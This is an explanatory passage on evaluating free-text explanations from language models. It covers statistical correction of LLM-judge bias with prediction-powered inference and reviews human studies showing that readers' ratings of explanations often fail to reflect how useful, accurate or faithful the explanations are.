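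The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and colleagues published it in the journal *Science* in 2023. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, relying only on the few human labels gives an imprecise result, while relying only on the judge gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over the large set and uses the small set to estimate how far off it is:

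corrected pass rate = judge's rate on the large set + (people's rate − judge's rate on the small set)

Suppose a language model judge passes 80 percent of 2,000 explanations. The judge and a person both rate another 200 explanations, chosen at random from the same system. They disagree on 16 percent of these, and the human pass rate is 12 percentage points lower than the judge's. The corrected pass rate for the 2,000 explanations is 80 − 12 = 68 percent.

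The standard error has two parts, one for each set. The judge's verdicts on the large set have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. On the small set, what matters is the difference between the two verdicts. It is −1 for the 14 percent of explanations that only the judge passed, 1 for the 2 percent that only the person passed, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.16 − 0.12² = 0.1456. The standard error is therefore

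√(0.16/2,000 + 0.1456/200) = 0.028

or 2.8 percentage points. If the judge also passed 80 percent of the small set, people passed 68 percent of it, and their labels alone would give the same estimate with a standard error of √(0.68 × 0.32/200), or 3.3 points.

Correcting the bias matters far more here than the gain in precision. From the judge's verdicts alone, the researcher would have reported 80 percent with a standard error of 0.9 points, which looks very precise but is badly wrong. About 270 human labels on their own would give the same standard error of 2.8 points, so the judge's 2,000 verdicts improved precision only as much as roughly 70 more human labels would have. Even an unlimited number of verdicts from this judge would improve it only as much as about 100 more.

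A judge that disagreed with people on only 5 percent of the explanations and overstated the pass rate by 3 points would help much more. The standard error would be 1.8 points, which would take about 540 human labels to reach without the judge. If the judge disagreed on 30 percent and had the same 12-point bias, the standard error would be 3.9 points, and the researcher would do better to ignore the judge.

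A later version, PPI++, avoids this by adjusting the weight given to the judge's verdicts, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes. In the original example, the best weight is about two thirds, which lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 2.7 points. If the judge were useless, the weight would shrink towards zero, leaving only the human labels.

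The correction applies only to the average, so it doesn't help a developer who needs to know which of the 2,000 explanations are bad. The 200 also have to be a random sample of the same kind of explanation. If the researcher picks the ones with suspiciously low scores, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

To compare two systems, a researcher needs human labels for both, because the judge may overrate one more than the other, perhaps because the judge model also wrote that system's explanations or because they sound more confident. Subtracting the same 12 points from both pass rates would not correct for that difference. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. If the people who label the 200 explanations also accept "slower", the corrected pass rate will be too high, even if its standard error is small.

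## Do explanations that people rate highly help them?

Human labels can correct a model judge's scores only if the labels are sound, but a rating records what a reader thinks of an explanation, which may differ from how much it helps them. Someone who reads the false claim that metal conducts heat more slowly than wood might rate it 5 out of 5 for clarity and informativeness, then buy a metal bench for a cold garden, expecting it to feel warmer than a wooden one. The programmers who preferred ChatGPT's wrong answers about code similarly favored explanations that misinformed them.

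Ratings also rise with features that don't obviously help readers. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, people gave higher ratings to longer explanations (a rank correlation of 0.46) and, less strongly, to explanations that a readability formula scored as harder to read. The raters weren't necessarily wrong, because longer explanations may contain more of what readers want, and extra detail can make a text harder to read. But nobody measured what the readers could do afterwards, so the ratings don't show whether these explanations helped them more.

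### Three tests of use

One way to measure an explanation's usefulness is to have people answer a question, read the explanation and answer again. In the spoons example, the question might be which of two benches will feel colder on a winter morning.

Another way to test whether explanations help people is to show them a model's answers, with or without explanations, and have them decide which to accept. Researchers should report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, because overall accuracy can rise only because readers become more trusting. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time, and readers accept 70 percent of its right answers and 70 percent of its wrong ones. Their decisions are correct 62 percent of the time. If explanations make them accept 90 percent of both kinds, their accuracy rises to 74 percent, although they are no better at telling right answers from wrong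 ones.

People can also see the model's answer and explanation for one question, then guess its answer to a related one, such as which spoon feels hotter in a sauna. A reader who has seen an explanation about conduction can work out that the model should say "metal", while one who has only seen "Metal feels colder than wood does" might guess wood.

### Early evidence against ratings

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether model-written explanations helped people answer questions in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* The explanations came from three models that are long out of date, including an early GPT-3. Five people answered each question, read an explanation and answered again. The researchers called an explanation useful if the majority answer changed from wrong to right, and not useful if the majority was wrong after reading it. If the majority was right both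 times, they could not tell whether the explanation was useful.

On yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, 17.8 percent of the explanations were useful and 35.0 percent were not. On elementary science questions, the figures were 15.3 and 54.9 percent. The 17.8 percent may overstate how useful the explanations were, since people who guessed at random each time on a yes-or-no question would go from wrong to right 25 percent of the time.

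This test doesn't check whether an explanation is true. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the early 20th century. An explanation that dated the movement's start to the late 1600s counted as useful because it led people to the right answer.

Testing people on new questions gave stronger evidence. The researchers had GPT-3 generate variations on the original questions, such as changing whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland to whether it is bigger than Disneyland, and had people check them. Useful explanations of the original questions helped people answer the new ones, while explanations in the "not useful" group often made their answers worse.

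Annotators also judged the explanations on eight properties, including factual correctness, new information and redundancy. No single property or pair of properties was enough to predict which explanations would help, though larger combinations predicted this somewhat better.

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, but they measured how useful the explanations were to a model rather than to people. Two versions of GPT-2, one trained only to explain and the other also trained to answer questions, wrote explanations for ECQA, the commonsense dataset. Three of the researchers judged that 28.5 percent of the explain-only version's explanations gave a valid line of reasoning, compared with 10.7 percent of the other's. A separate small model then answered the questions with the explanations as input. Its accuracy was almost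 the same with either set, at 46.0 and 46.8 percent, and higher than the 33.8 percent it reached without explanations.

The small model could use such poor explanations partly because it had trained on similar ones. When it had trained only on human explanations, the generated ones lowered its accuracy to 25.3 and 23.1 percent. A person reading a model's explanation for the first time has had no such training, so the result is weak evidence about human readers.

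### Accepting right and wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested newer explanations in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited 125 high school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

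One group of 25 saw only the answers. Each of the other four groups also saw one of the following: R1's reasoning trace (the text it writes before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments. After each verdict, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer.

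| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Called helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |

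Explanations that argued only for the answer made participants more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong, and participants called these explanations helpful most often. Palod and colleagues conclude that only explanations with arguments both for and against the answer made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Their figures don't fully support this. With no explanation, participants accepted right answers 6 points more often than wrong ones. That gap was 21 points with either arguments for and against or the full trace, and about 15 with the other two. The trace raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. If the result holds up, arguments for and against are still the better choice where accepting a wrong answer would be harmful.

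Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points. The 4-point rise in wrong answers accepted with the one-sided argument could easily be chance, and so could the 7-point fall with arguments on both sides.

Participants' verdicts were not always more accurate when they rated an explanation as helpful. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83 percent of the time and the trace 56.5 percent of the time, but their verdicts were no more accurate with the argument. They accepted 87 percent of answers when they called the trace helpful and only 36 percent when they called it unhelpful, but they were right less often when they called it helpful (56 percent against 67). Participants seem mostly to have called traces helpful when they found them convincing. Those who saw arguments for and against, however,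 judged more accurately when they called the arguments helpful (64 percent against 51).

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions, but their decisions were no more accurate on average and their confidence was no better matched to their accuracy. Persuasive explanations also made them take longer to decide. Plausible explanations likewise made most model judges accept more wrong answers.

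### When readers already know the answer

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people resist bad arguments about everyday life. They used 100 commonsense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. For each question, GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against both the right answer and one wrong answer. The right answer to the radio question was "bedroom", and the argument against it was that many people share their home, so a bedroom may not be private.

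The researchers collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). People rated the answers rather than the explanations, so the study measures how the arguments affected readers' beliefs. The table averages ratings across the two datasets that the questions came from. The ratings without arguments are from an earlier study.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
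|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Arguments for and against | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Arguments in favour of an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when a text argues that something obvious is plausible, readers take it to mean *only* plausible. Arguments against an answer lowered its rating whether it was right or wrong. Every type of argument shrank the difference in ratings between right and wrong answers by at least a third.

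Giving people arguments on both sides did not help here, although it looked promising with the examination problems. An objection may teach something to people who can't solve a physics problem, but people who already know that a bedroom is private gain nothing from hearing that it might not be.

When annotators rate explanations and also decide whether the answers are right, an explanation can shift their view of the answer, which then affects how they rate the explanation. Annotators should therefore give their own answer before they see the explanation.

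### More confident, but hardly more accurate

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. The volunteers predicted again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

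That is about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. Some of the extra confidence may also have come from considering the same question twice, since no group guessed again without an explanation. But even if the explanations caused only half of the increase, the volunteers' confidence grew far more than their accuracy justified.

The volunteers' notes show when explanations helped. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer used this to predict the answer to a question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a volunteer changed a correct guess to a wrong one, predicting that the model would call police work dangerous.

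Hong and Roth also gave the prediction task to language models, whose accuracy rose by about 15 to 31 percentage points on average with explanations. Some of this gain may come from the models guessing more often, because they first decided whether they could infer an answer. Still, researchers who tested usefulness only on models could badly overestimate the benefit to people.

### A study where explanations helped

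*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit. Eighty university students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong. Three of the four groups also saw either ChatGPT-5's explanation, an expert's explanation, or the probability the model gave each option. Students chose their own answers and earned money for each correct one.

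| Shown with the model's answer | Students' accuracy | Agreed when model was right | Corrected model when wrong | Understanding (1–5) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | – | – |
| Model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.40 | 4.45 |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 3.26 | 4.00 |

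A student who copied every answer from the model would have scored 60 percent. Only the group with the model's explanations beat that score, by following the model more when it was right and correcting it more when it was wrong, and greater trust alone could not have produced both effects.

The ratings also matched performance. Students rated the model's explanations highest for understanding, clarity and trust, and the three kinds of help ranked in the same order for understanding as for accuracy. However, students gave probabilities higher trust ratings than the expert's explanations, although they performed worse with probabilities. Even with the most useful explanations, students left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

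The same researchers got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a grid. In a study of 27 students, accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the model's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8 percent) when they saw an explanation. Only the explanation raised their confidence. Half of the explanations were heatmaps instead of text, so the result isn't purely about free-text explanations.

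### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is that readers can check some explanations more easily than others. An LSAT logic question contains the argument that students have to analyse, so they can compare each step of an explanation with the text. For a visual puzzle, readers have to turn the explanation back into shapes, and checking a chemistry explanation may take knowledge they lack.

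The examination study offers some support for this. Among participants who thought they could solve a problem with more time, correct verdicts rose from 47 percent with no explanation to 61 percent with the one-sided argument. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, they rose only from 47 to 51 percent. The evidence is weak because the groups are small and based on people's own estimates of their ability.

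In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 undergraduates to find errors in solutions to school arithmetic problems, which the students were able to check. Some saw plain text, and others saw the same reasoning in an interactive form, such as a diagram they could step through. Students located the wrong step 66 percent of the time in plain text and 85 percent in the diagram. Their ratings broadly followed their performance, with the diagram rated highest for understanding and finding errors.

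But ease of checking can't be the whole reason, because the students in the LSAT study could also check the expert explanations, which helped them much less than the model's. ChatGPT-5 may have written better explanations for this purpose than the experts, or than the older models in the other studies. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their two tasks differed in several ways, including the model and the quality of its explanations. A better test would give the same explanations to people who can check them and people who can't.

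### Why a high rating doesn't show faithfulness

In the examination study, participants said in 83 percent of responses to the one-sided argument that it helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. But DeepSeek V3 wrote that argument afterwards, from the question and R1's answer alone, so it could not have been an account of what R1 did. The figure for the trace that R1 wrote before answering was only 56.5 percent. A trace isn't necessarily faithful either, but the comparison shows that people were rating plausibility, meaning whether a text looked like a sensible route to the answer.

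Herrewijnen and colleagues give a reason why people can rate an explanation highly even when it is not faithful to what caused the model's answer. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, without access to a record of what caused that answer. It may also explain the same answer differently on another run. Readers could find both explanations convincing, and their ratings would not show which one, if either, was faithful.

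Testing whether explanations help people can't establish that the explanations are faithful either. Having people predict the model's behaviour comes closest, because they have to get that behaviour right and not just the facts. But an explanation can improve their predictions by stating a fact that the model is likely to use in later answers, even if that fact played no part in the original one. Hong and Roth accordingly don't claim that GPT-4's explanations were faithful.

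Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also judge explanations by whether they help people make better-informed decisions and act on them, a quality they call actionability. A medical system might present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Researchers would evaluate the system by comparing doctors' decisions with and without the explanations, measuring accuracy, time, workload and how often doctors overruled good advice. Herrewijnen and colleagues haven't tested this proposal.

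They want actionability to complement faithfulness, not replace it, because they think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strict for some decisions. A doctor deciding whether a patient has pneumonia needs the evidence to be true and relevant, whether or not the model relied on it. But a hospital deciding whether to trust the model with other patients, or a developer trying to fix it, needs to know what caused its answers.

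### What to add to a rating study

Including explanations with known faults helps to expose a ceiling effect and also guards against misleading ratings. For the spoons, half of the readers could see "Metal conducts heat away from the hand faster than wood does" and the other half could see the same sentence with "slower" in place of "faster". If the correct version averages 4.3 and the faulty one 4.1, the ratings mostly reflect how the sentence reads. If the faulty one averages 2.0 instead, readers are noticing the error in the physics.

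If readers also have to say which explanations are wrong, the proportion of wrong ones affects how to interpret their accuracy. In the arithmetic study, nine of the ten solutions that each student saw contained an error. Students gave the correct verdict 73.5 percent of the time with plain text and 85.6 percent with the diagram, but someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent. Asking students to locate the wrong step was a much better measure, because they couldn't do that by calling every solution wrong. An even split between right and wrong solutions also keeps that strategy from scoring well, although it may make readers more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use.

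A study can also add a task alongside the rating scale. Readers first answer the question themselves, then read the explanation, answer a new question that depends on the same reasoning, and finally rate the explanation. They shouldn't find out whether they were right until after the rating, because knowing may affect it. A comparison group does the same task without an explanation. The study needs about 350 answers from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 60 to 70 percent, and more if each person answers several questions.

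Readers rate the same explanations they use for the task, so researchers can check whether the higher-rated ones led to more correct answers. If they did, ratings alone may be enough to evaluate more explanations of the same kind with similar readers. Otherwise, the ratings show only which explanations people liked.
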